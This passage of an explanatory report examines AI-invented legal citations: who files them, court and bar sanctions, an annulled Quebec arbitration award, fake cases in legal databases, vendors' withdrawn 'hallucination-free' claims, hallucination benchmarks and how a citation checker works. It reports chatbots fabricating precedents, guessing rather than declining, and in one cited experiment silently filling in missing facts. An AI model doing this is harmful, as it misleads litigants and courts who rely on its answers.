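Lee could not clearly classify the remaining 18% of his entries. He counted lawyers representing themselves, and companies without a lawyer, among the 64%. He also warned that his figures do not show which group makes more errors, since that would require knowing how many papers each group files. According to a figure Lou and Shin cite, 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 had at least one self-represented party. If the share is still close to that, self-represented parties file a disproportionate share of the false citations in federal court. In state courts, about three-quarters of civil cases have a self-represented party, so 60% would not be unusually high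 there.

The consequences for these people vary widely. A run of entries in Charlotin's database from May 2025 includes 14 of them, from several countries. Seven got a warning or a reminder of the rules, and the outcome for one is blank. Two had a motion denied or struck, one with permission to file again. The other four lost a claim, an appeal or a request, had to pay money, or had their right to bring new cases restricted. One of the four, a former solicitor fighting his removal from the profession, cited at least 27 cases that his regulator could not find. The High Court in London threw out his appeal and ordered him to pay £24,727.

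The clearest example of someone losing a claim is *Newbern v. Desoto County School District*, in federal court in Mississippi. Newbern sued a police officer and others. American law protects officers from such suits unless earlier decisions had clearly established that what they did was illegal. To prove this, she cited nonexistent decisions that were unusually close to her facts. The judge dismissed her federal claims against the officer, partly as a penalty, but let her pursue claims under state law, in part because a child's interests were at stake. No one proved that she had used AI, though Charlotin thinks the invented cases strongly suggest it. It is also unclear whether she lost because of them, since there may have been no real decisions that would have helped her.

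Fines are less common than warnings. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge* found at least 24 self-represented Americans in the database whom courts had ordered to pay money. The largest sum was more than $66,000. Pfefferkorn had counted 160 cases involving self-represented Americans by October 2025, and the number grew quickly afterward, so at most 15% ended in a fine. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that the hallucinations were often only one reason for the penalty, and that many of those fined were "vexatious litigants", people who keep bringing baseless cases. The worst penalties are therefore a poor guide to what happens to someone who trusts a chatbot once.

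Besides lacking a commercial database, these people often do not know that AI can make cases up, according to court decisions that Liu and colleagues cite. Their incomplete accounts of the facts also make a false answer more likely. In one experiment that Lou and Shin describe, models given incomplete requests filled in the missing facts without any notice 41% of the time. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting came disproportionately from people filing for the first time, who have never had a judge's warning.

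### What people without lawyers gain

A bankruptcy court in North Carolina said in 2025 that self-represented people stand to gain the most from AI's potential to widen access to justice. Many of them would have no help without a chatbot. In 2013, 98% of tenants facing eviction in New York had no lawyer.

They also need help with drafting. In an experiment that Lou and Shin describe, ordinary people and lawyers wrote claims from the same facts on a mock court website. Retired judges, who did not know who had written each claim, gave the ordinary people's claims lower marks overall, partly because those writers were worse at reporting legally relevant details. A chatbot could fix some of that by asking the right questions, without citing any cases.

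The share of federal civil cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.33% before chatbots became widely available to 16.94% afterward, according to Cohen-Sasson. This could mean that people with good claims are no longer giving up, or that chatbots are encouraging hopeless suits.

Lou and Shin doubt that better models will close the gap between people with and without lawyers. Lawyers know which facts to give a model and can judge what it returns, so they may gain more from each improvement. A tenant could still be better off with a chatbot than without one. But a lawsuit is a contest, so if the landlord's lawyer improves faster, the tenant may write a better answer and still lose more often.

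A randomized trial would give the most useful evidence on whether the benefit of chatbots outweighs the harm. Courts or legal aid offices could offer some self-represented people a chatbot, others the same chatbot with a program that checks whether cited cases exist, and the rest the usual leaflets. Researchers would then record who answered the claim on time, who won, who had to pay costs, and how many hours the opponent and the court spent. They would also need to look up every citation, including those nobody complained about. If about half of the people normally got a good result, the trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to detect an improvement of five percentage points.

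In a made-up example, a chatbot raises the chance that a tenant with a valid defense keeps her home by five percentage points, and keeping it is worth $4,000 to her. The average gain is $200 per tenant. If one tenant in 100 files a fake case as a result, each fake would have to do $20,000 of damage to the tenant, the landlord and the court together to cancel out the gain. Eaton's filings did more damage than that, but a fake that a judge spots and answers with a warning does far less. If the chatbot improved the tenant's chances by only half a percentage point, $2,000 of damage per fake would be enough. The balance depends heavily on the size of the benefit, which nobody has measured well, so people who are confident about it in either direction are mostly guessing.

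### Judges and arbitrators who rely on invented cases

Sixteen of the 1,345 incidents in the April 2026 count (about 1%) involved judges, and Demir also notes that the documented cases include judges' own orders. But a false citation does more damage in a decision than in a brief, because the losing party has to obey the decision unless another court overturns it.

The best-documented example is an arbitration in Quebec. In arbitration, two sides agree to accept the ruling of someone they have chosen instead of going to court, and courts will usually not reconsider whether that ruling was correct. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), a clinic was claiming millions from a public health authority. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim on August 8, 2025. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that he had relied on five fake sources (three court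 cases, an academic article and an arbitration ruling) and on a real labor decision that did not support his point.

Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on April 22, 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an award over AI-generated reasoning. Sheehan held that arbitrators may not hand the decision itself over to AI, though he did not forbid them to use it. He gave the two sides 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). The health authority lost a ruling in its favor, and both sides had to argue the dispute again, although neither had caused the problem.

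The clinic had a large claim and could afford to check the ruling and challenge it. A tenant or debtor who loses in a busy local court is much less likely to look up the cases in the judge's order, and may not know that judges can make this mistake. Decisions therefore probably contain more false citations than have been found, and the undiscovered ones may well be concentrated in the cases of people who can least afford to appeal.

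### Fake cases in legal databases

Castel attached a copy of the "Varghese" opinion to his order to show readers what the lawyers had filed. Every page carried a warning not to cite it. Westlaw and LexisNexis still added its full text to their databases with the rest of his decision, and linked its citations to other fake cases. A law librarian who had been watching for the order noticed by the next morning and wrote to contacts at the companies. Within a few days, according to the UNC Law Library, both had replaced the text with an image without searchable text or links.

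Many more decisions have mentioned fakes since then. On June 5, 2026, Lexis had 889 decisions with a warning label and Westlaw had 797. Both companies leave the false citations in the text, because the decisions would make no sense without them, but try not to link them to anything. They have sometimes linked a fake name by mistake to the real case at the same reference. Lexis was introducing a new system in June to prevent this.

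So far the damage looks small. According to Lexis, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by June 2026. Only one of those courts had cited "Varghese", and that was to explain the danger of invented cases. Lawyers who read the decisions on Westlaw or Lexis will see the label. A chatbot that searches ordinary web pages may find the fake name in an unlabeled copy of a decision and mistake it for a precedent, but there is no evidence yet of how often this happens.

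### Harms that nobody has measured

Castel worried about harm to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions and to parties whose conduct was invented, such as China Southern, which was falsely described as bankrupt. Fake opinions could harm both in principle, but no judge or airline seems to have shown that one did. People read about these cases because a court has exposed the fake, which also clears the judge and the airline.

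Cynicism about lawyers and courts would be easier to measure. Researchers could ask people how much they trust a court before and after reading about a case like Payne's, but no one appears to have done so.

Castel's last fear was that someone would dishonestly cast doubt on a genuine ruling. There is no well-known example of that. Payne's case is nearly the opposite, because she had good reason to question an order whose citations were false. If judges keep signing such orders, people will have more reason to doubt rulings, and it will be harder to dismiss those who only pretend to.

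### The people early warnings left out

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues warned that false legal advice from a language model could harm users who follow it. Those users include people without lawyers, who became the largest group harmed, so a laboratory that took the warning seriously could have foreseen the harm to them.

It did not cover opponents who pay to search for nonexistent cases, clients whose lawyers trust a chatbot, or people bound by a court or arbitration ruling based on invented authorities. If anyone else had named these groups by November 2022, the warning was not widely known. Most of them never used the chatbot, so they would not have seen the notice on its home page and could not have protected themselves by following it.

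## What courts and bar regulators did, and whether it deterred anyone

Courts have penalized whoever signed the filing, to protect opponents and clients who never used the chatbot and can do little to guard against its mistakes. In the three years after *Mata*, the heaviest penalties rose from a $5,000 fine to about $110,000 plus the loss of the client's case. Other judges still imposed $1,000 or only a warning, and the number of cases involving invented citations kept rising until early 2026.

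### From small fines to dismissal

In January 2024, the federal appeals court for New York ruled on the conduct of Jae Lee, a lawyer who had cited an invented case to it. The judges did not fine her. They referred her to the court's Grievance Panel and told her to give her client a copy of the decision. *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, described it as the 13th such case its writer had seen in a year. According to the law blog Internet Cases, the panel could pass the matter to a committee with the power to end Lee's right to practice before that court. Losing that right would hurt a lawyer far more than a fine of a few thousand dollars, but the punishment comes later, if at all, and other lawyers are less likely to hear about it.

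Most judges imposed fines. In her July 2025 order in *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Anna Manasco of the Northern District of Alabama listed fines of $500 to $5,000 in comparable cases, plus the $31,100 that K&L Gates and another firm had to pay. She thought such penalties had failed. Her order concerned lawyers at Butler Snow, a large firm defending the former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit.

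Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two routine motions and added five false citations without checking any. William Cranford, who signed and filed the motions, reviewed the additions by Reeves, his supervisor, only for grammar and typing errors. William Lunsford, who led the group, allowed his name on both motions and assumed that somebody else checked citations. The firm had warned all its lawyers in June 2023 that a language model's output can look perfectly researched but be wholly inaccurate. Its policy required written permission to use such tools and a full check of the results, and Reeves admitted ignoring it.

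Manasco publicly reprimanded the three men, reported them to the state bar and disqualified them from the case, but she fined nobody. She also made them send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at their firm. She wanted a penalty that would make this misuse of AI "unprofitable", and she saw that a fine does little when the client keeps the lawyer on. Disqualification can hurt the client too, but here the state attorney general had other lawyers ready to take over.

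Judge Manasco also rejected two arguments for leniency. Judge Castel had treated the severe publicity as a reason for leniency toward Mata's lawyers, but Manasco refused to leave professional discipline to the news media. Butler Snow pointed out that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called that "a stroke of pure luck" and thought that reducing the sanctions because of it would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of the law to let a chatbot supply the citations.

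Two months later, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined Amir Mostafavi, the lawyer who had used four chatbots, $10,000. James Mixon, the court's managing attorney, wrote in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that Mostafavi had used ChatGPT to improve his brief and the other three to check the result. Even so, 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were false, according to the University of Wisconsin's law library blog, WisBlawg (2025). The judges considered the appeal itself too ordinary to warrant a published opinion, but they published one as a warning.

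Joanne Couvrette lost her case in federal court in Oregon, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, because of fake citations in her lawyers' briefs. She had sued her two brothers for $12 million and control of the family winery. Her lawyer, Stephen Brigandi of San Diego, was not licensed in Oregon, so a Portland lawyer, Tim Murphy, served as local counsel. Three briefs filed over five months contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight false quotations, according to *Parade of Horribles* (2026), an article on NWSidebar, the Washington State bar's blog. When the fakes were discovered, her lawyers gave no explanation and offered only to file a list of corrections if the brothers asked for sanctions.

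On December 12, 2025, Judge Mark Clarke dismissed the claims with prejudice, so Couvrette cannot bring them again. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that Brigandi has to pay about $15,000 in fines and $80,000 toward the brothers' legal fees. Murphy owes another $14,000 in fees. He said he had not written, reviewed, signed or submitted the briefs, but the judge punished him for not taking a meaningful part in the case, which is the purpose of requiring local counsel.

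Dismissal usually punishes a client for something the lawyer did, but Clarke thought Couvrette shared the blame. The brothers' lawyers said she had probably written the briefs with AI herself, and neither she nor Brigandi answered the accusation. Couvrette has said she will appeal. Clarke called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary lawyer risks.

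The Sixth Circuit combined several penalties in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026). Van Irion and Russ Egli had filed briefs in three related appeals over a fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee, and the court found more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact in them. It ordered the lawyers to pay $15,000 each to the court, reimburse the defendants' legal fees for all three appeals, and pay double the usual court costs. It also referred the matter to the chief judge for possible discipline. The court did not punish the client, Glenn Whiting, because it had no evidence that he took part. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court never found that the lawyers had used AI.

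| Case | Date | Money | Other penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | June 2023 | $5,000 fine, shared by two lawyers and their firm | Letters to the client and to six judges |
| *Park v. Kim* (Jae Lee) | January 2024 | None | Referral to the court's grievance panel |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | July 2025 | None | Reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the bar |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* | September 2025 | $10,000 fine | Published opinion |
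| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | December 2025 | About $110,000 in fines and fees | Claims dismissed for good |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | March 2026 | Two fines of $15,000, all fees on appeal, double costs | Referral for possible discipline |

Fines grew less than the totals suggest. The Sixth Circuit fined each lawyer $15,000, saying that smaller fines had not worked and that the misconduct covered three cases. That is $5,000 per lawyer per case, the same amount as the single fine shared by the two lawyers and their firm in Mata. Most of the growth in the totals came from making lawyers pay the other side's legal fees, which compensates the opponent as well as punishing the lawyer.

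### What the heaviest penalties punished

Penalties still varied widely in early 2026. In February the federal appeals court in Denver fined a lawyer $1,000 and referred her for discipline over a brief with seven invented cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*. She had admitted using ChatGPT and said she never meant to mislead anyone. About seven weeks later, in *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, a court in Manasco's district suspended a lawyer for three months and ordered him and his firm to pay more than $47,000 in fees, according to UIC Law Library.

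The number of fakes explains little of this compared with how the lawyers behaved once someone noticed them. Brigandi quietly removed the false material and refiled his argument. When the Sixth Circuit ordered Irion and Egli to say who had written their briefs and how they had checked the citations, they replied that the order was void because a clerk had signed it, and accused the judges of harassment. They were also appealing earlier sanctions at the time. While Irion was still writing these briefs, a trial court suspended him for five years for lying to it.

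Judges have good reason to punish lying more than carelessness, but this gives lawyers only a weak incentive to check their citations. A lawyer who skips the check can expect a small fine if they apologize promptly. In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), the lawyer, Mayeaux, admitted that he had not fully verified his citations, expressed remorse, and proposed a $1,000 sanction for himself. *Johnson v. Dunn* is the clearest exception among these cases, because the Butler Snow lawyers confessed within days and still lost the work.

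English judges have threatened harsher penalties than they have imposed. In June 2025 the High Court considered two lawyers' cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. One, a barrister, had cited five nonexistent cases on behalf of a homeless man seeking housing. The other, a solicitor, had relied on his client's research, which included 18 nonexistent cases. The judges listed possible responses, including a public rebuke, a costs order, referral to a regulator and contempt of court proceedings, which can end in prison. They thought the barrister's conduct could justify contempt proceedings but did not start them, and referred both lawyers to their regulators. They wrote that guidance alone was not enough and told the profession's leaders to take practical steps.

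### Certificates and existing powers

Some American judges tried to prevent invented citations instead of punishing them. Days after *Mata* made the news in May 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, began requiring everyone who appeared before him to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person had checked what it drafted. Others only warn about AI. A notice from the Southern District of New York allows ChatGPT but cautions that "unqualified reliance" on it may leave a filing full of invented case law and lead to sanctions.

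In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule much like Starr's. Lawyers and people without lawyers would have had to certify that a human had reviewed all AI-generated text for accuracy and approved it, according to the wording quoted in King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024) reported that a Texas federal judge joined the lawyers who opposed the rule. Some opponents thought it would discourage useful work with AI. An article in The Texas Lawbook called the proposal largely redundant and predicted that it would lead to side disputes, presumably because the parties could contest each certificate.

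The Fifth Circuit dropped the proposed rule in June 2024. In its notice, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, it reminded lawyers that existing rules already required them to check their filings. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) tested that position. A trial judge had penalized a lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, for suing without investigating his client's claims, and his colleague Heather Hersh wrote the reply brief in his appeal. The appeals judges listed 16 invented quotations in the brief, many of them about when courts may impose sanctions, and five other serious misstatements.

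Hersh first told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges checked the summaries on the free websites she named and could not find the quotations. She admitted using AI only when they asked her directly, and said she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe her and fined her $2,500. They relied on a rule that lets an appeals court discipline "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar", and on a court's inherent power to punish abuse of its process. They said they would probably have been more lenient if she had been open with them. Jaffer won his appeal anyway, because the trial judge had not given him enough opportunity to defend his investigation.

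A certificate would probably not have stopped Hersh. She was prepared to tell judges that AI only tidied her paragraphs, so she could have signed one without much trouble. It would have made her false statement easier to prove, but the court punished her without it. A certificate seems more useful for people who do not know that chatbots invent cases, especially those without a lawyer, because it warns them just before they file.

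The existing rules have gaps. Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence, which is what Reeves and Cranford filed, and Alabama's ethics rule on honesty to the court forbids only statements the lawyer knows to be false. Manasco had to rely on her inherent power, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. Similarly, the rule on frivolous appeals let the Sixth Circuit award fees and costs but not impose a fine. Both courts still found authority to punish the lawyers, so the Fifth Circuit was right that judges can punish this conduct without a special rule. But a judge who sees only ordinary carelessness in a motion about evidence may have no clear basis for a penalty.

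### What bar regulators have required

Regulators have mostly restated duties lawyers already had. In July 2024 the American Bar Association, whose model ethics rules most states follow in some form, issued *Formal Opinion 512* on generative AI. It tells lawyers to understand what their tools can and cannot do, protect clients' confidences and not bill for hours the tool saved them. The amount of checking may vary with the tool and the task, but lawyers must review AI output, including the citations, and correct errors before submitting it to a court. The opinion is advisory, and no lawyer can lose a license for violating it alone. The Florida Bar's advisory opinion, issued in January 2024, permits generative AI on similar conditions.

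Other states want something more specific, and Demir described where the measures stood in October 2026:

| State | Measure | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Courts have to adopt policies on their own use of generative AI that address hallucinated output | In force |
| California | Lawyers would have to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate | Proposed by the state bar |
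| Texas | Whoever signs a filing would vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Proposed |

The California bar's proposal would fill the kind of gap that Manasco found, because a lawyer could break the rule by not checking a citation, even if she did not know it was false. The Texas wording covers invented cases and also false quotations and holdings, which the Fifth Circuit now sees more often. Unlike a certificate about AI use, it does not require anyone to decide whether a spell-checker counts as AI.

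Neither proposal would add much to a lawyer's duty in practice. Their main advantage is that they are easy to enforce. A judge or regulator has to establish only that the case does not exist and that the lawyer did not look it up, without deciding what the lawyer believed about chatbots.

### Opponents who are expected to notice

In *Noland*, the opposing lawyers asked the court to make Mostafavi pay their fees. The judges refused because those lawyers had not reported the false citations, or even noticed them. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) described it as possibly the first ruling to touch on whether lawyers have a duty to detect an opponent's fake citations. Murphy's penalty in Oregon applied a similar expectation to a lawyer on the same side.

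Courts depend on opposing lawyers to catch invented citations. The prisoner's lawyer in *Johnson v. Dunn* found all five false citations, and in *Whiting* a footnote in the city's brief led the judges to start checking. Opposing lawyers have to read the main cases in a brief anyway to answer it, and they have the most to gain from finding a fake.

But most of them do not catch everything. In a case that reached the Eastern District of Pennsylvania in 2025, the judge noticed several inaccurate quotations and misused authorities in a motion. He began drafting an order demanding an explanation, then waited to see whether the other side's brief would have false citations too. It had none, but the other side had flagged only one false quotation in the motion. Liu and colleagues cite half a dozen rulings and filings to support the view that opponents, law clerks and judges are badly placed to catch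 such errors.

Refusing fees also means that the lawyer who filed the fakes pays less because the other side missed them, while a client who did nothing wrong pays to answer a false brief. It would make more sense to award the fees and require that a share go to the court, or to offer opponents a fixed sum for each fake they report. Either would encourage lawyers to check for fakes without making the innocent client pay when they miss one.

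### Why the cases multiplied anyway

UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases with AI-related errors in 2025, an average of about 92 a quarter, and more than 220 in the first quarter of 2026. These figures may seem to support Manasco's 2025 argument that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite".

Continued filings with fake citations don't establish that the warnings failed to deter lawyers. Judges see the lawyers whom the warnings failed to reach, but not those who read about *Mata*, looked up their citations and removed a fake before filing. The total also depends on how many people use chatbots. If ten times as many people draft filings with AI and the number of bad filings rises fivefold, the risk per user has halved. Nobody has counted AI-assisted court filings well enough to say whether this happened.

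Lawyers who had already been warned provide better evidence. In June 2025, a judge in another case reprimanded Hersh for reckless conduct, wrote that he trusted she had learned her lesson, and suggested that a repeat would likely cost her money. She filed the *Fletcher* brief about three months later. Irion kept filing false citations after a five-year suspension. Reeves had received warnings from his own firm. These cases show that a warning or penalty does not reliably change the recipient's behavior, but they don't establish how often it does, because a lawyer who reforms does not appear in a second court opinion.

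The size of the penalties explains part of the failure. Take a lawyer for whom checking a brief costs $150, the figure used earlier. If one in 100 lawyers who are caught has to pay $110,000 and the rest pay $1,000, the average penalty is $2,090. The effect depends on what the lawyer believes about the tool:

| What the lawyer thinks | Expected loss if discovery is certain | Is checking worth $150? |
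|---|---|---|
| 49% chance that the brief contains a fake | About $1,020 | Yes, if the chance of discovery is above about 15% |
| 1% chance that the brief contains a fake | About $21 | No |

A lawyer who knows the risk would therefore check his citations even at today's average penalty, unless he expects to escape notice, but one who trusts the tool still has no financial reason to check. Even if discovery were certain, courts would have to impose more than $15,000 in every case to give him one, which would be very harsh on people who made one honest mistake. It would be easier to convince him that the tool invents cases more often than he thinks.

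This calculation leaves out reputation and the license to practice, which matter more to most lawyers than $2,000. It also assumes that lawyers know the penalties. The Fifth Circuit listed news stories, training courses, scholarly articles and judges' warnings, and concluded that no lawyer could plead ignorance any longer. That is a reasonable legal standard, but *Hill v. Workday* and similar cases suggest that lawyers can know about the general danger and still not expect it from the product they are using.

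People without lawyers have much less reason to know about these cases. They do not take professional courses or read the legal press, and many of them will go to court only once. A fine can at most deter them in a second lawsuit, and sometimes it fails to do even that. In December 2025 a federal judge in Ohio imposed a $1,500 sanction on a man seeking disability benefits and restricted his future filings, partly for what the judge called an "apparently ongoing" use of AI that produced fabricated citations, according to Mealey's *Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant* (2025).

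Liu and colleagues warn that heavier sanctions could also deter too much. If people without lawyers face serious penalties and cannot reliably check citations, some may stop using AI altogether, even where it helps them. Canadian courts can more fairly expect such people to check, because the national database, CanLII, is free. In *O.K. v Southern Ontario Secondary Schools Association* (2025), which Liu and colleagues cite, an Ontario tribunal observed that finding out whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

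If sanctions deter lawyers but hardly anyone else, the share of cases that involve lawyers should fall. Liu and colleagues report that the share from people without lawyers has risen every year, which is consistent with that prediction. But the recent change is small, from 58% of the American cases in October 2025 to about 60% in June 2026. Growth in the number of people suing without a lawyer could explain that increase even if no lawyer had become more careful.

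### Telling fear of sanctions from better tools

The quarterly count began to fall in 2026, just after the heaviest penalties. Judges could claim the credit, but the tools were changing as well. To separate the two, researchers would need to know how often chatbots still produce fakes and how often those fakes reach a court. If m is the share of false citations in what the tools write, and f is the share still there when people file, the share that people catch is

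1 − f/m

If the tools people use invent 6.57% of citations, as GPT-5.1 did, and 1% of the citations in AI-drafted filings are false, people are catching about 85% of the fakes. A year later, the share of false citations in filings might fall to 0.3%. If the tools then invent only 2%, people are still catching about 85%, and better tools explain the whole improvement. If the tools still invent 6.57%, people are catching about 95%, so they must be checking more carefully.

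Liu and colleagues have the prompts to measure m and could run them on each new model, with web search turned on where most users have it on. Measuring f would require a random sample of filings and a way to tell which ones AI had drafted. A rise in checking would not prove that sanctions caused it, since people may have started using software that looks up citations for them.

Ordinary citation errors could provide another test of whether sanctions deter lawyers. Lawyers got volume and page numbers wrong long before chatbots, and a better chatbot doesn't correct the parts of a brief that a person writes. If fear of sanctions is making lawyers look up every citation, these errors should become rarer too. If invented cases disappear while these errors stay as common as before, better chatbots are probably the main reason for the decline in invented cases.

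Researchers could also use existing federal cases to test whether certificates work. Many federal courts assign new cases to judges at random, and some judges require a certificate while others in the same courthouse do not, so researchers could compare the citations in briefs filed before the two groups. If one brief in 170 normally contains an invented case, and requiring a certificate halves that rate, about 8,000 briefs from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. No one seems to have published such a comparison, though judges and lawyers have argued about certificates since 2023.

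## Whether the makers of the tools changed them

Judges could punish people who cited invented cases in court filings, but Rule 11 gave them no power over the companies whose chatbots had produced the cases. Those companies changed their products after 2022. OpenAI connected ChatGPT to the web and reworded its warning, some developers' models became much more likely to answer "I don't know", and most legal software firms that had promised hallucination-free products stopped making that promise. It is harder to show that the court cases caused any of these changes, because developers were already working to reduce false answers and seldom mentioned courts when they explained a change.

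### Search, warnings and terms of use

OpenAI was working on web search before it released ChatGPT. In December 2021 it described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited the pages it used. Paying ChatGPT users got a browsing mode in 2023, and in October 2024 OpenAI added search with linked sources to ChatGPT. Free users got it that December, two years after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI promoted the feature for news, sports scores, stock prices and the weather.

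A link makes a citation much quicker to check, and a model that has just found a real opinion is less likely to make one up. But ChatGPT does not search before every answer, and it can misread what it finds, as the legal research tools did in 2024.

In its first notice to users, OpenAI said only that ChatGPT could occasionally make errors. By the end of 2023 it had put a line under the text box warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The new wording is better because it drops "occasionally" and asks users to check, but Steven Schwartz still would not have learned from it that the program could invent a whole court opinion.

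By March 2023, two months before *Mata* made the news, OpenAI's usage policies barred tailored legal advice unless a qualified person reviewed it. A later version similarly bars such advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", according to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*. These rules bind the user, and ChatGPT still answers a tenant who asks for help with a motion. That help may be valuable to her, but the rules do little to protect anyone except OpenAI, because its own product lets users ignore them.

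### Guessing and admitting ignorance

Search cannot help when the case a lawyer wants does not exist. The model then has to admit that it found nothing. OpenAI published a comparison in September 2025, in a post about the paper by Kalai and colleagues, that shows how much models can differ in this respect. It gave two of its small models the same short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
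|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Per 100 questions, the newer model gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. Almost any lawyer would accept that exchange.

A year later, the leading companies had moved very different distances in this direction. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how well models recall facts in law, business, health and other fields. The firm's hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model got right:

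hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by its Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November at its highest effort setting, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra usually guessed when it could not answer correctly.

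Astra's 59% rate applies only to the questions it did not answer correctly, not to all its answers. If Astra answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, a 59% rate on the other 30 would produce about 18 wrong answers. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got more questions right.

A program can also get a low rate by declining to answer, and one that always replied "I don't know" would score 0%. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a rate of 11%, so it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Argon's net score was outside the top three, so with a 4% rate it can't have got more than about half of the questions right. It rarely gives a wrong answer, but it leaves many questions unanswered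 that a rival could have answered correctly.

Carbon's balance looks much better than Fable's for a lawyer who needs precedents, but Fable's may be better for someone trying to recall the name of a film. The test covers recall in many fields, so none of these figures measures the share of court citations that a model with web search would invent.

Models have improved on this test. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that all but three models were more likely to answer a hard question wrongly than correctly. Carbon now gives about 13 right answers for each wrong one, although Artificial Analysis has since removed the easiest questions.

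Developers also publish their own rates. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2% the same afternoon, Fortune (2026) found. It also lowered the figure for an older model from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the model's performance. A buyer can't compare that 2% with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because the versions differ and the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

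### What legal vendors promised

Companies that sell AI to lawyers had made bolder claims than OpenAI. Damien Charlotin compared their current web pages with archived copies, in a review that beSpacific publicized in June 2026. He found that most of the main vendors had overclaimed, though they had been somewhat more cautious than he expected. He had thought they would have promised perfection at first and retreated later.

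| Company | Earlier claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis | A 2024 post promised "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" in its title | The title now has "Trustworthy" instead, and the opening paragraph with the claim is gone |
| Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023 | Its CoCounsel tool "does not make up facts" | Thomson Reuters speaks of reducing hallucinations and asks users to verify everything |
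| vLex | Its library would "ensure only real cases and materials are referenced" | The company switched to "trust but verify" after mid-2024 |
| CourtAid | Its tool stood out by "eliminating the potential for misinformation and hallucination" | The 2023 post is still online, but the company seems not to have repeated the claim |
| UnlikelyAI | "Hallucination-free" was the first thing on its home page in mid-2025 | The phrase is gone, though the company still implies it |

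The web address of the edited LexisNexis page still contains the old wording, and the Australian version of the post keeps the original title. Harvey, one of the first companies in the field, seems never to have promised perfection, and it published its hallucination rate and a benchmark in 2024.

Some lawyers had believed the advertising. One lawyer quoted the LexisNexis paragraph to a court to explain the reliance on Lexis+ AI, but the judge still imposed a $3,500 fine. Another had been wary of AI because of stories about invented cases, but started using the program Eve after the company assured the firm in training sessions that it had safeguards to minimize hallucinations. Charlotin looked only at written marketing and suspected that salespeople had been more optimistic. Lenden Webb's account of his CoCounsel sales representative fits that suspicion.

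Softer advertising doesn't show that the tools have improved. Charlotin thinks they are much better than they were, and he calls it foolish to cite the 2024 test by Magesh and colleagues against today's versions. He is right that the old percentages are out of date, but buyers can't know how far the figures have fallen until someone publishes new ones. Magesh and colleagues had complained that the original promises came without any evidence.

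### How a citation checker works

Another response is to sell a second program that checks the first one's citations, as Charlotin does. He profits if lawyers worry about fake cases, so he is more credible when he says that there are few of them and that the number is falling. He also has a reason to believe that better tools explain the decline.

The checker that Liu and colleagues built uses a language model that can search legal databases and the web. It keeps a written list of what it has to verify, marks each item as correct, hallucinated or pending, and chooses its next search from what is still open. The work comes down to five steps:

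1. Read the passage and list each citation, along with any quotation and the point the case supposedly supports.
2. Look up the volume, reporter and page on CourtListener and compare the case name. "Varghese" would fail here.
3. If nothing turns up, search by name or on the web, because the free database may simply lack the case.
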